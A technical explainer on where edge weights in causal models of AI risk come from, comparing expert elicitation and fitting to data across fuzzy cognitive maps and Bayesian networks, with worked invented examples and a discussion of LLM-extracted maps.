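# Expert judgement and historical data as sources of edge weights in causal models of AI risk

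## What is a causal map of AI risk, and what do its edge weights mean?

A causal map is a diagram of causes and effects. Its nodes, or concepts, are factors whose level can rise or fall, and an arrow from one concept to another means that the first affects the second. In a causal map of AI risk, the concepts might include spending on computing power, the capability of AI systems, how widely companies deploy them, the resulting accidents, and the rules governments impose in response. Such a map helps answer questions that involve several causal steps, such as whether a limit on deployment would reduce accidents or commercial pressure would undo most of its effect.

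That question can't be answered from the arrows alone, because two influences often push the same concept in opposite directions and the outcome depends on which is stronger. So modellers give each arrow an edge weight, a number for the direction and strength of the influence. They get the number from expert judgement (an elicited weight) or estimate it from past measurements (a fitted weight). The number means different things in different kinds of map, so elicited and fitted weights can be meaningfully compared only once its meaning is clear.

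### From cognitive maps to maps of AI

*Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI* (Gruetzemacher and Paradice, 2019) traces the idea of a causal map to psychology, where Edward Tolman wrote about "cognitive maps" in rats and people in 1948. In the 1970s, the political scientist Robert Axelrod borrowed the term for directed graphs of what social scientists and decision makers believe about causes. These maps were qualitative, so nobody could use them to simulate what would follow from a set of beliefs.

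Bart Kosko, an electrical engineer, supplied the missing arithmetic with the fuzzy cognitive map (FCM), which he introduced in 1986 according to IEEE's *Fuzzy cognitive maps*. An FCM has weights from −1 to 1, allows loops, and runs by repeatedly updating its concepts. "Fuzzy" means that both the concepts and the causation between them come in degrees. *Beyond DAGs* (Osoba and Kosko, 2019) reports that Kosko built the first published FCM from a 1982 newspaper editorial by Henry Kissinger on peace in the Middle East, with concepts such as Islamic fundamentalism and the strength of the Lebanese government. That map formalized one commentator's opinion and was not based on measurements.

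Gruetzemacher and Paradice proposed applying such methods to human-level AI (HLAI). A 2009 workshop of 13 experts had failed to produce a roadmap to it because participants favoured routes that matched their own research, and the organisers came away with a set of milestones instead. Gruetzemacher and Paradice argued that a directed graph could represent many competing routes at once. They liked FCMs in particular because one map can combine subjective expert knowledge with technology or economic indicators. Even so, they ranked FCMs below scenario network mapping, a workshop method without numerical weights. In that method, about 20 participants link 30 to 50 scenarios and can break each one down into smaller scenarios.

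In a companion paper, *A Holistic Framework for Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher (2019) credited the FCMs he had suggested with flexibility but rated their quantitative value as limited. For cases that need probabilities, he proposed judgmental distillation mapping instead. Forecasters give probability distributions for the nearest-term technologies, and a simulation carries these along expert-judged causal links to produce timelines for later ones. His dissertation, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, later developed and demonstrated two new mapping techniques.

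### How a fuzzy cognitive map runs

Each concept has a value between 0 and 1 for the degree to which it is present. At every step the model computes a new value for each concept from the current values of its causes:

xⱼ(t+1) = f( Σᵢ wᵢⱼ xᵢ(t) )

Here xᵢ(t) is the value of concept i at step t, and wᵢⱼ is the weight on the arrow from i to j. A rise in i pushes j up if the weight is positive and down if it is negative. A weight of zero means there is no arrow. The function f maps the sum into the range from 0 to 1. A common choice is the logistic function f(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−cz)), where the constant c sets how steep the curve is.

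An invented map, with weights chosen only for illustration, links five concepts: compute spending (S), capability (C), deployment (D), incidents (I) and restrictions (R). Its arrows are S→C (0.7), C→D (0.6), D→I (0.5), I→R (0.4), R→D (−0.5) and D→S (0.6). The map has two loops. In one, deployment brings in money for more compute, which raises capability and so increases deployment. In the other, deployment causes incidents, which lead to restrictions that reduce deployment.

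The table below shows one update with c = 1, starting with every concept at 0.5. The last column gives the concepts' values once further updates no longer change them.

| Concept | Sum of incoming influences | After one update | At rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending S | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 0.574 | 0.577 |
| Capability C | 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 | 0.587 | 0.600 |
| Deployment D | 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05 | 0.512 | 0.520 |
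| Incidents I | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.562 | 0.565 |
| Restrictions R | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 | 0.550 | 0.556 |

After three updates, the values no longer change at three decimal places. They have reached a fixed point, where another update returns the same values. The levels themselves mean little, since the logistic function turns a sum of zero into 0.5, so a map with no arrows would settle at 0.5 everywhere. The useful information comes from comparing runs. To test a policy, a modeller holds one concept at a chosen level and lets the others adjust, which Osoba and Kosko call clamping. In the example, changing the clamped level of restrictions from 0 to 1 lowers the level at which deployment settles from 0.589 to 0.465, but lowers incidents only from 0.573 to 0.558, because the effect weakens at each arrow it passes through.

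Some maps never settle into a single state but repeat the same sequence of K states forever, with K greater than 1. This is called a K-step limit cycle. Osoba and Kosko illustrate it with a small map of dolphins and sharks in which each concept is either on or off. The map follows a four-step cycle in which a shark appears, the dolphins bunch together and flee, they tire, and they rest, which attracts a shark again. When Osoba and Kosko keep the shark concept on to represent a determined pursuer, the map enters a three-step cycle instead.

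The five-concept map also cycles if each concept can only be on or off and switches on when its incoming sum is above zero. If the run starts with spending alone, the next states are capability alone, deployment alone, spending and incidents together, and then capability and restrictions together. Deployment then receives 0.6 from capability and −0.5 from restrictions, a total of 0.1, so it comes on again and the last three states repeat. A map of five on-off concepts has only 32 possible states, so every run must eventually return to a state it has already visited.

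So the same six weights give a steady state under one choice of f and an endless cycle under another. The results also depend on the update rule. *Survey of Various Fuzzy and Uncertain Decision-Making Methods* (2026) describes an extension of FCMs to uncertain weights in which each concept's previous value is added to the sum before f is applied. Under that rule, the first update would put capability at 0.70 instead of 0.59. A weight of 0.7 therefore has no fixed meaning until the modeller also states the update rule and the steepness of f, and experts who pick "strong" on a rating scale usually haven't specified either.

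### Bayesian networks

The main alternative is the Bayesian network, a causal map without loops in which each node has a probability for every combination of the states of its parents (the nodes with arrows into it). Suppose that deployment depends on capability and restrictions, and that each of the three can be high or low. The network then needs four probabilities of high deployment, one for each combination of capability and restrictions, where the FCM has two weights. With ten such parents, the network would need 1,024 probabilities.

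The extra numbers let a table show how one cause's effect depends on another. An invented table, for example, might put the chance of high deployment at 90% when capability is high and restrictions are loose, 40% when capability is high and restrictions are tight, and 10% whenever capability is low. Restrictions then matter only when capability is high. An FCM adds up its influences before it applies f, so it has no direct way to express this dependence.

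An FCM has the advantage of allowing loops. A Bayesian network can't contain either of the example's loops as drawn, so the modeller would have to delete an arrow from each, or give every concept a separate copy for each year and run the arrows from one year to the next. *Agentic Chunking and Bayesian De-chunking of AI Generated Fuzzy Cognitive Maps* (2026) argues that Bayesian networks lack feedback and so have no dynamics. That is true of the basic form. The year-by-year version does have dynamics, but it needs many more nodes and probabilities.

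Osoba and Kosko also give two practical arguments for FCMs. Merging two experts' Bayesian networks can create a loop, in which case the result is no longer a Bayesian network, whereas a weighted average of two FCMs is always another FCM. Exact calculation in a large Bayesian network can also become intractable, while an FCM needs only multiplication and a squashing function, though this hardly matters for a map of five or ten concepts. They acknowledge that an FCM gives "pattern predictions" without the numerical precision of a probability model, and that it is poor at reasoning backwards from an observed effect to its likely causes, which is a real drawback for someone investigating an AI incident.

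### Why the numbers are not interchangeable

A weight of 0.6 in a fuzzy cognitive map (FCM), a conditional probability of 0.6 and a regression coefficient of 0.6 measure different things. If one is substituted for another, the model will still run, but its results will be wrong.

Edge weights cannot all be conditional probabilities as they stand, because some are negative. A modeller can fix this by rewriting "restrictions lower deployment" as "restrictions raise non-deployment", though this doubles the number of concepts. Osoba and Kosko raise a more serious objection about chains. In a chain from A to B to C, the probability of C given A does not in general equal the probability of B given A times the probability of C given B. For example, A could be "the developer keeps the model's weights private", B "the developer publishes the weights" and C "someone misuses the model". A and B exclude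 each other, so the product is zero, yet someone could still misuse a private model. This is a problem for reading a weight as a conditional probability, but not for Bayesian networks, which avoid the error by summing over all the states of B. Osoba and Kosko also cite a theorem by the philosopher David Lewis, which shows that the probability of "if A then B" cannot in general equal the probability of B given A. They conclude that a probabilistic reading of an FCM arrow may be no more than a rule of thumb.

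Conditional probabilities can also be high where no influence exists. In the five-concept map, spending and restrictions both follow deployment, so high spending would tend to go with tight restrictions even though no arrow runs from one to the other. A better candidate for conversion is the chance of high deployment when someone sets capability high, minus the chance when someone sets it low. This difference runs from −1 to 1 and has the right sign, but it is still a change in a probability, whereas an FCM weight acts on a degree. Osoba and Kosko illustrate the distinction with a forecast of a 20% chance of light rain, where the 20% is a probability and the lightness of the rain is a matter of degree. Similarly, a value of 0.565 for incidents in the example means that incidents are present to a middling degree, not that there is a 56.5% chance of an incident.

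A regression coefficient, which comes from fitting an equation to past data, is the change in one measured quantity that goes with a one-unit change in another while the other variables in the equation stay fixed. It has units, such as benchmark points per tenfold increase in spending. An FCM weight has none, and it is not even a slope on the map's own scale. With the logistic f, a small change in concept i changes concept j at the next step by

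c · xⱼ(1 − xⱼ) · wᵢⱼ

times as much, where xⱼ is the value of j after the update. At the resting point of the example capability is 0.600, so the slope from spending to capability is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.7, or 0.168. The weight of 0.7 overstates the immediate response by a factor of about four. With c = 5, and capability again at 0.6, the same weight would give a slope of 0.84.

Converting a regression coefficient into an FCM weight requires information that neither number contains. Suppose past data show 3 more benchmark points for each tenfold increase in spending, and the modeller sets the 0-to-1 scale of S to cover four tenfold increases and that of C to cover 60 points. Moving S across its whole range then adds 12 points, a fifth of the range of C, so the slope on the map's scale should be 0.2. When capability is at 0.6, this slope is divided by 0.24, which gives a weight of 0.83. When capability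 is at 0.9, the divisor is 0.09 and the weight is 2.2, which an FCM does not allow. No single FCM weight can therefore reproduce a straight-line relation in the data everywhere. The conversion also assumes that one step of the map lasts as long as the lag in the regression, and that the coefficient measures a causal effect.

### Neither a date nor a probability of catastrophe

In *The Agentic Leash*, Panda, Adigun and Kosko (2026) built an FCM about AI by having a large language model read a *Wall Street Journal* article on ChatGPT by Kissinger and colleagues. The model picked out 15 concepts and set each weight according to the verb the article used. The map settles into a four-step limit cycle, which they read as a prediction that generative AI will grow in waves. The cycle moves from wide use and growing knowledge to ethical leadership alongside new dangers, then to misplaced trust and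 misinformation together with scientific discoveries, and then back to wide use, but without the ethical leadership. Because the weights come from the article's verbs, the cycle is best read as a consequence of the article's claims. A second model given the same article and guided instructions produced a map of 20 concepts.

A wave in that cycle could last six months or ten years, because the step from t to t+1 has no defined length. Every arrow also acts in exactly one step, although new restrictions may take years to arrive and a price cut can raise deployment within days. To derive dates from the map, a modeller would have to set the length of a step, add delays to the slow arrows and tie each concept to something measurable.

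Estimating the probability of catastrophe takes further steps. Someone has to define catastrophe as an event that either happens or does not, because an output such as "incidents at 0.565" is not an event. They then have to put probability distributions on the uncertain starting values, weights and outside shocks, and count how often the event occurs over many runs. Any errors in those distributions carry over into the estimate. Osoba and Kosko report a result that could easily be misread as a probability. They built an FCM of the "Thucydides trap", Graham Allison's account of how a rising power and a ruling power slide towards war, and applied it to the United States and China. The map ended in war-like conflict for nearly 80% of its input scenarios. As Osoba and Kosko say, this figure counts all the scenarios as equally likely. It would be the probability of war only if the scenarios were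 equally likely in reality and the weights were right.

### What it takes for a map to be reliable

A reliable map has three separate properties. It forecasts accurately on data its makers did not use to build it. Its uncertainty is calibrated, so that, for example, its 90% intervals contain the true value about 90% of the time. Its ranking of interventions stays the same when the weights change slightly.

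A forecaster who gives very wide intervals for everything may produce forecasts that are well calibrated but useless. A map can rank interventions in the same order under every plausible set of weights and still be wrong because an arrow is missing. A basic fuzzy cognitive map (FCM) produces single values without intervals, so its calibration cannot be tested until someone replaces each weight with a range or a distribution.

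For policy, the ranking of options often matters most. In the five-concept map with the logistic f, clamping restrictions fully on brings incidents to 0.558, and clamping spending fully off brings them to 0.563, so restrictions come out slightly ahead, though full restrictions and zero spending may not be comparable policies. Restrictions stay ahead until the weight on R→D shrinks from −0.5 to about −0.14, so the ranking can survive a large error in that one weight. In the on-off version, a much smaller error changes the outcome. If the weight on R→D is −0.6 instead of −0.5, restrictions exactly cancel the push from capability, deployment does not come back on, and all five concepts turn off permanently.

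Published maps give mixed evidence on how much exact weights matter. When Osoba and Kosko replaced the fractional weights of their Thucydides map with −1, 0 or 1, the map gave similar equilibrium predictions, so in that case the predictions depended mostly on the signs of the arrows. Adigun, Panda and Kosko (2026), in *Combining Relevant Expert Knowledge Using Mixtures of Feedback Fuzzy Cognitive Maps*, found more variety when they made seven altered copies of a 13-concept map of the causes of stroke to stand in for seven experts. One copy had a single fixed point as its only nontrivial equilibrium, another had only a three-step cycle, and a third had a five-step cycle and two fixed points. But the alterations were drastic, since they kept, deleted or reversed each arrow at random and added noise across the whole map. The result shows what happens when experts disagree about the basic structure,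 and is only weak evidence about the effect of an error of 0.1 in one weight.

How much care a weight deserves therefore depends on the map and how someone wants to use it, and the best source for the weight probably does too. Analysts can measure both ends of an arrow such as S→C because spending and benchmark scores are recorded as numbers. For I→R and R→D, there are few past cases of AI incidents leading to binding rules, and fewer in which anyone measured how the rules affected deployment. Published models of AI risk still have to put numbers on such arrows. The question is whether those numbers should come from experts, a fit to historical data, or a combination of the two, and whether the answer should be the same for every arrow.

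## How are expert judgements turned into edge weights?

To get an edge weight from an expert, modellers can ask for an influence rating or a relative comparison. In an influence rating, the expert says how strongly one concept affects another, such as how strongly deployment affects incidents. In a relative comparison, the expert says which of two influences is stronger and by how much, such as whether capability or restrictions affect deployment more. People call both pairwise judgements, although the pair is a cause and its effect in a rating and two influences in a comparison.

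### Ratings and comparisons

Most expert-built FCMs use ratings, since one answer can supply both the sign and the strength of an arrow. DEMATEL, a method that dates from work at the Battelle institute in Geneva in the 1970s, also starts from ratings, typically from 0 (no influence) to 4 (very high influence). The analyst averages the experts' ratings, scales them down into a matrix D, and adds up direct and indirect influence:

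T = D + D² + D³ + … = D(I − D)⁻¹

Here I is the identity matrix, D² holds the influences that pass through one other concept, D³ holds those that pass through two, and so on. In the five-concept map, spending has no arrow to deployment, so the entry for that pair is zero in D, but it is positive in T because spending affects deployment through capability. T is useful for ranking concepts by their total influence, but its entries should not serve as FCM weights, because an FCM already passes effects along its arrows at every update and would count the indirect effects twice. Standard DEMATEL ratings also have no sign, so restrictions would appear to push deployment in the same direction as capability does.

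The analytic hierarchy process (AHP), which the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, is based on relative comparisons. Suppose an expert compares three influences on deployment: capability, restrictions and public trust. Each cell below gives the strength of the row's influence as a multiple of the column's.

| | Capability | Restrictions | Public trust | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
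| Capability | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0.56 |
| Restrictions | 1/2 | 1 | 3 | 0.32 |
| Public trust | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.12 |

These answers conflict slightly. If capability is twice as strong as restrictions, and restrictions are three times as strong as trust, capability should be six times as strong as trust, but the expert said four. AHP finds a compromise with the principal eigenvector of the matrix, the set of shares v for which Av = λv with the largest possible λ. Perfectly consistent answers about n influences give λ = n, and conflicts raise it. Here λ is 3.018, so the consistency index (λ − n)/(n − 1) is 0.009. Dividing that by 0.58, the average index for randomly filled matrices of this size, gives a consistency ratio of 0.016, well below the usual limit of 0.1. If the expert had called trust twice as strong as restrictions and kept the other answers, the ratio would have been 0.19, and the analyst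 would have asked again. A low ratio means only that the answers fit together, and even perfectly consistent answers can be wrong.

The shares also omit the signs and overall size of the weights, which an FCM needs. They don't show that restrictions lower deployment, and they fit weights of 0.56, −0.32 and 0.12 just as well as weights a tenth of that size, which would barely affect deployment. The modeller has to add the signs and at least one influence rating to set the scale. If the expert rates the arrow from capability to deployment at 0.6, the weights for restrictions and trust are −0.34 and 0.13.

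### From words to a number

Experts often rate influences in words such as "medium" or "very high". *FCMpy* (Mkhitaryan, Giabbanelli and colleagues, 2021) presents a software package that converts such words into weights in four steps.

The modeller first gives each word a membership function, which measures how well each possible weight fits the word. In the package's example, "high" is a triangle that starts at 0.5, peaks at 0.75 and ends at 1, while "very high" rises from 0.75 to a peak at 1. A weight of 0.875 is therefore half "high" and half "very high".

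The next step, implication, adjusts each triangle to the share of experts who chose that word. In an example from Mkhitaryan and colleagues, 50% of the experts say "high", 33% "very high" and 16% "medium". Under the Mamdani rule, the modeller cuts off the top of each triangle at the corresponding share, so "high" becomes a plateau at 0.5. The Larsen rule has the modeller shrink the whole triangle instead. Aggregation then merges the resulting shapes into one outline, usually by taking the highest value at each point. Finally, defuzzification reduces the outline to a single number, most often its centroid, the point at which the shape would balance.

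If "medium" is a triangle from 0.25 to 0.75, the Mamdani rule with the centroid gives a weight of 0.70 for this case. The Larsen rule gives 0.72. Taking the middle of the highest plateau gives 0.75, and averaging the triangles' peaks, weighted by how many experts gave each answer, gives 0.79. The experts' answers are the same each time, so the differences come entirely from the modeller's choices. Even if every expert says "very high", the centroid gives 0.92 rather than 1, because the balance point of a triangle always lies inside it.

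In a simpler case, three experts rate the arrow from deployment to incidents (D→I) as "low", "medium" and "high", with peaks at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The outline is symmetrical, so its centroid is 0.5, the same weight that averaging the three peaks would give without the four fuzzy-logic steps.

### Why disagreement is not the same as uncertainty

The standard deviation of the three ratings is about 0.2, which measures how much the experts differ from each other. Reporting the weight as 0.5 ± 0.2 would misrepresent this disagreement as an estimate of how far the weight may be from the truth.

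All three experts could say 0.5 because they had read the same report, and the spread would then be zero even if the report was badly wrong. Or each could think anything from 0.1 to 0.9 was plausible and still offer 0.5 as a best guess. Spread can also overstate uncertainty. An expert thinking of chatbots and another thinking of power grids may rate D→I differently although they agree about both. They need a more precisely defined concept, or two separate concepts.

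Dividing the spread by the square root of the number of experts, as one would for repeated measurements, makes sense only if their errors are independent and cancel out on average. Suppose that each expert's error has a standard deviation of 0.25 and that the errors of any two experts have a correlation of 0.6. The error of the average then has a standard deviation of

0.25 × √((1 + 0.6(n − 1))/n)

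which is 0.21 with three experts and still 0.20 with thirty. The visible spread would be only about 0.16, since the part of the error that the experts share doesn't show up as disagreement. On AI risk, where people read the same few papers and often work in the same few places, some correlation of this kind seems very likely, though 0.6 is only an illustration.

Modellers have simple ways to describe disagreement. Mkhitaryan and colleagues' package calculates the entropy of the answers, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of experts who chose each word. This is 1.46 bits for the panel that split between "medium", "high" and "very high". But entropy ignores how far apart the answers are, so three experts who say "low", "medium" and "high" get the same score (1.58) as three who say "strongly negative", "none" and "strongly positive". The package also flags experts who disagree about the sign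 of an arrow, which is probably the more useful check. If half a panel says 0.5 and the other half −0.5, the average is zero, and the arrow disappears from the map even though the experts disagree sharply about it.

### Asking for a range

Modellers commonly capture an expert's own uncertainty by asking for quantiles. The expert gives a median, which the true value is equally likely to fall above or below, a low value that it has a 5% chance of falling below, and a high value that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. The modeller then fits a smooth distribution to these answers.

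Modellers usually choose a Beta distribution for a weight that must lie between 0 and 1. The distribution has two parameters, α and β, with a mean of α/(α + β) and a variance of αβ/((α + β)²(α + β + 1)). Suppose an expert gives D→I a median of 0.5, a low value of 0.23 and a high value of 0.77. A Beta distribution with α = β = 4 fits these answers almost exactly and has a standard deviation of 0.17. A curve with two parameters can't always fit three answers exactly, so a careful modeller shows the expert the curve and asks whether it looks right. If the sign of the weight is uncertain, the modeller can rescale the distribution to run from −1 to 1.

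When several experts give ranges, an equally weighted mixture of their distributions includes both each expert's uncertainty and the disagreement between them. For example, three experts might give distributions with means of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, each with a standard deviation of 0.17. The variance of the mixture is the average variance within the distributions (0.028) plus the variance between their means (0.042), so its standard deviation is 0.26. Averaging the experts' quantiles instead would give a distribution about as narrow as a single expert's. Neither method accounts for errors that all the experts share.

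A more basic difficulty is that a quantile describes an expert's uncertainty about a quantity that someone could measure, and nobody can measure an FCM weight. The modeller can instead ask a more definite question, such as "if the number of companies using AI agents doubled, by what percentage would reported incidents rise?", and then convert the answer into a weight using the scales and the steepness of f, as for a regression coefficient.

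*Structural Refinement of Bayesian Networks for Efficient Model Parameterisation* (Drury, Barons and Smith, 2025) describes the main protocols for questioning groups of experts in this way. In the Delphi method, experts answer anonymously over several rounds with controlled feedback, and the organisers average any estimates that still differ. In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), a facilitator leads a discussion before anyone gives an estimate and then steers the group towards a consensus. In the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), experts make private estimates, discuss them and revise them privately, and the organisers then combine the results. SaferAI, a non-profit that builds quantitative models of AI risk, also elicits probabilities from experts. Such exercises take a lot of time, and Drury and colleagues quote UK government guidance that recommends using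 rougher methods to identify the few quantities that deserve a full elicitation.

### How many judgements a map needs

A map with 20 concepts has 20 × 19 = 380 ordered pairs, each of which could have an arrow. At one minute per pair, rating them all would take an expert more than six hours. If experts first identify which arrows exist and then rate only those, they save most of that time but may miss arrows that nobody thought of.

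In a Bayesian network, each yes/no parent doubles the number of probabilities a node needs, so a yes/no node with five such parents needs 2⁵ = 32. In practice, experts have to supply many of these numbers. Drury and colleagues cite a review of environmental risk networks in which 69 models stated their sources. Of these, 18 relied on expert judgement without learning from data, and 41 combined the two.

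One remedy is the noisy-OR model, which needs only one number for each parent: the chance qᵢ that cause i, when present, produces the effect on its own. The probability of the effect is then

P = 1 − Π(1 − qᵢ)

where the product runs over the causes that are present. If five possible causes of a serious incident have chances of 30%, 20%, 10%, 10% and 5%, an incident has a probability of 57% when all five are present. Five answers have replaced 32.

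Noisy-OR assumes that each cause works through its own independent mechanism and that no cause weakens another. The basic version also assumes that the effect never happens without a cause, although modellers often add a "leak" probability for causes outside the map. Noisy-OR cannot represent a cause that matters only in combination with another. In the invented table from the previous section, high deployment had a probability of 90% with high capability and loose restrictions, 40% with high capability and tight restrictions, and 10% with low capability. If high capability and loose restrictions are the two causes and the leak is 10%, loose restrictions alone add nothing to the leak. Noisy-OR therefore gives them no effect and predicts 40% where the table has 90%.

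Ranked nodes are meant for concepts on an ordered scale, such as "very low" to "very high". In *Using Ranked Nodes to Model Qualitative Judgments in Bayesian Networks*, Fenton, Neil and Galan Caballero consider a node with two parents, where all three nodes have five states. The node's probability table has 125 cells, and in their experience experts who fill in such a table by hand contradict themselves in various ways. Their method places the states on a hidden scale from 0 to 1. For each combination of the parents' states, it generates the child's probabilities from a normal curve cut off at 0 and 1. In the simplest version, the centre of the curve is a weighted average of the parents. The expert supplies a weight for each parent and the width of the curve, which makes three numbers instead of 125.

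Only the ratios between the weights affect the centre, so shares from relative comparisons can be used here directly, although they are incomplete as FCM weights. A parent that lowers the child's value needs a reversed scale.

An average isn't always the right rule. *Technical properties of Ranked Nodes Method* (2021) explains that the expert first picks one of four functions to describe how the parents combine. Fenton and colleagues give the example of software testing, which is effective only if the testers are good and put in effort. Their expert said bad testers who work hard achieve close to "very low" effectiveness, and good testers who hardly try achieve "low". With weights of 3 for staff quality and 1 for effort, a weighted average gives these cases 0.3 and 0.7. The weighted minimum they used instead gives 0.3 and 0.5, which is closer to the expert's description but still somewhat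 too high.

Ranked nodes also assume that the expert is equally sure about every combination of parent values, that the child's probabilities have a single peak, and that raising a parent's value always moves the child in the same direction. The last assumption fails for workload, since people concentrate badly when they have too much or too little to do. Fenton and colleagues deal with this by adding a node for whether the workload is normal.

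Modellers can also simplify the map. If a node has five yes/no parents, removing the weakest cuts its table from 32 probabilities to 16. Merging two similar parents into one intermediate node with a fixed rule, such as "either is present", has the same effect. According to Drury and colleagues, experts can say which parents matter least without much difficulty, so modellers can use quick influence ratings to help decide where detailed probabilities are worth the effort.

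### Mixing several experts' maps

Experts often draw different maps as well as giving different weights. Kosko and his co-authors combine them with a weighted average of the edge matrices, the tables that list every arrow's weight:

E = v₁E₁ + v₂E₂ + … + vₘEₘ

The mixing weights v are non-negative, add up to 1 and can reflect how much the modeller trusts each expert. If an expert left out a concept, the modeller adds a row and a column of zeros for it.

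Those zeros can weaken an arrow even when every expert who considered it agrees on its weight. In an example from Panda and Kosko's *Controlled Causal Hallucinations Can Estimate Phantom Nodes in Multiexpert Mixtures*, three experts have mixing weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Two of them include both C₂ and C₃ and give the arrow from C₂ to C₃ a weight of −1. The third leaves out C₃, so the arrow's weight in the mixture is −0.7. An expert who overlooked a concept counts the same as one who considered it and found no effect. Averaging only over the experts who included both concepts would avoid this, but if only one expert in ten included both, that expert's arrow would enter the map at full strength.

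Panda and Kosko expect that, with enough similar experts, a mixed map will approach the real system "through some form of the law of large numbers". That again requires the experts' errors to mostly cancel out, which doesn't happen when experts share the same errors.

Averaging weights can also hide a disagreement about outcomes. In the on-off version of the five-concept map, suppose one expert gives the arrow from restrictions to deployment a weight of −0.4 and another gives it −0.8. If the run starts with only spending switched on, the first expert's map cycles forever and the second's switches off. The averaged map, with a weight of −0.6, also switches off, so its result doesn't show that the first expert's map cycles. Running the two maps separately and reporting both results would be more informative.

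Adigun and colleagues propose mixing weights that depend on the question. They transform each expert's map and the whole mixture, run them from the same starting state, and measure the distance between the pattern each expert's map settles into and the mixture's. Experts whose patterns are further from the mixture's get more weight. This follows the law of evidence, which treats evidence as relevant if it could change what a court believes. In their test with the seven altered copies of the stroke map, the copy that started with half the total weight ended up with 8% to 13%, depending on the starting state, while another rose from 10% to between 15% and 18%.

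This finds experts who would change the answer, but an expert can also be far from the consensus because they made a mistake. The scheme allows for a credibility score, but Adigun and colleagues set it to 1 for everyone, and they had no real outcomes to check the result against. Weighting experts by their past accuracy is a different approach and needs questions with known answers.

### Extracting maps from text

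Many experts have already written down what they think causes what, and a language model can turn such a text into a causal map. Panda and colleagues have the model list the nouns, keep those that can rise or fall, and check every pair for a verb that links them, quoting the passage as evidence. They warn that without such guidance, models tend to confuse positive and negative influences and may invent arrows.

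Guidance made the results more similar but far from identical. Without it, Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted 12 concepts from the article by Kissinger and colleagues and GPT-4.1 extracted 24. With it, they extracted 15 and 20. An equal mixture of the two guided maps had 24 concepts, so only 11 appeared in both. Every arrow to or from the other 13 lost half its weight, because it was averaged with a zero from the map that lacked the concept.

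Panda and colleagues also compared a Gemini map with a human-made one, using a single paragraph on AI hallucination. The maps had different numbers of concepts and arrows but settled into the same limit cycle on the four concepts that corresponded. This is some evidence that the signs of the arrows are right, but much weaker evidence about the weights, since quite different weights can produce the same on-off pattern. *Causal Autoencoder-like Generation of Feedback Fuzzy Cognitive Maps with an LLM Agent* (2025) allows a stricter check because a model describes an existing map in words and then rebuilds it from the description, so the correct weights are known.

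More generally, verbs mix the size of an effect with the writer's confidence in it. "May devastate" describes a large effect that the writer isn't sure about, while "will slightly raise" describes a small effect that the writer is sure about. An FCM weight should reflect only the size of the effect.

The most developed attempt for AI risk is AMTAIR, a system Meyer built for the thesis *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2025). It turns arguments about AI risk into Bayesian networks. A language model first extracts the claims and the links between them, which a person can check before the model assigns probabilities. AMTAIR produced a network with 23 nodes and 29 arrows from Joseph Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI.

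The system is weakest at assigning probabilities. The thesis chapter *AMTAIR* includes a test sentence saying that people "usually don't run the sprinkler" when it rains. The system turned this into a 1% probability of the sprinkler running, though many readers would have picked 10% or 20%. Where a text gives no probability, the system assumes as little as possible. A yes/no node with no other information therefore gets 50%, which is very high for a rare disaster.

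For a human baseline, Meyer had two people with experience in formal logic independently extract a network from a 2022 paper by Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen on the risks of near-term AI. They agreed almost completely on the main concepts and links, but their probabilities differed by up to 30 percentage points, for example on the chance of nuclear conflict if AI compromises political decision-making. Each needed four to six hours, while AMTAIR took under two minutes. The chapter gives no score for how closely AMTAIR's output matched theirs, and its figure of 80% of human accuracy is hypothetical. According to another chapter, *Discussion*, the system can miss links that an author only implies.

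A difference of 30 percentage points in one probability can change a conclusion. In a policy example based on Carlsmith's model, Meyer lowers the probability that developers deploy a misaligned system from 70% to between 10% and 20%, and the risk of catastrophe falls roughly in proportion, from about 5% to 1.2%. Someone who had interpreted the text as meaning 40% instead of 70% would have started from a risk of about 3%.

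Language models can also turn texts into data, rather than extract the arguments in them. Kafantaris (2026), in *LLM for the development of FCM*, had a model score 1,505 hotel reviews on staff, value, noise and other aspects, and then fitted the weights to the scores. Staff had the strongest influence on guests' satisfaction, with a weight of 0.65. These are fitted weights, even though a language model supplied the measurements, because no reviewer had to say how strongly staff affect satisfaction.

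## How accurate are expert judgements of causal strength?

Kosko's case for averaging experts' maps relies on the strong law of large numbers, under which the average of many independent draws from a population approaches the population's mean. Osoba and Kosko apply the law to each arrow. If the experts are roughly independent, come from the same population and give answers with finite variance, their averaged map approaches that population's average map as more experts are added. They add that these conditions aren't strictly necessary, so an average of somewhat correlated experts may still be representative.

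But a map that represents expert opinion can still be far from the truth. The textbook *Fuzzy Cognitive Maps and Neutrosophic Cognitive Maps* makes the same appeal to the law, and describes an average that approaches the "underlying population opinion". To see how opinion and truth can come apart, write expert k's judgement of a weight as

eₖ = w + b + uₖ

where w is the true weight, b is an error that all the experts share, and uₖ is the expert's own error, which is independent of the others' and averages zero. The mean of m experts is then

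ē = w + b + (u₁ + … + uₘ)/m

and its expected squared error is b² + σ²/m, where σ² is the variance of the individual errors. More experts shrink σ²/m but leave b² as it was.

Suppose the true weight is 0.3, the shared error is 0.2 and σ is 0.25. With a hundred experts, the usual 95% confidence interval for the mean runs from about 0.45 to 0.55, which excludes the true value. Adding more experts would narrow the interval, but it would still be centred near 0.5.

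Osoba and Kosko warn that averaging doesn't help if the answers follow a distribution with very thick tails, such as the Cauchy distribution. FCM weights avoid this problem because they lie between −1 and 1 and so have a finite variance, but it could affect estimates of unbounded quantities, such as the expected damage from an incident.

They also note that experts agree on the sign of an arrow far more often than on its size, and that the same expert may give different sizes on different days. They therefore favour asking only for −1, 0 or 1 and averaging the answers to get fractional weights. However, this average measures agreement about the sign, which need not match the strength of the effect. It equals the share of experts who say "positive" minus the share who say "negative", so if a hundred experts all think an influence is positive but slight, the average is 1.

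Simulated experts can make averaging look safer than it is. Adigun and colleagues treated their stroke map as the truth and generated each artificial expert's map F from its matrix E:

F = c(E ∘ T) + d(U ∘ M)

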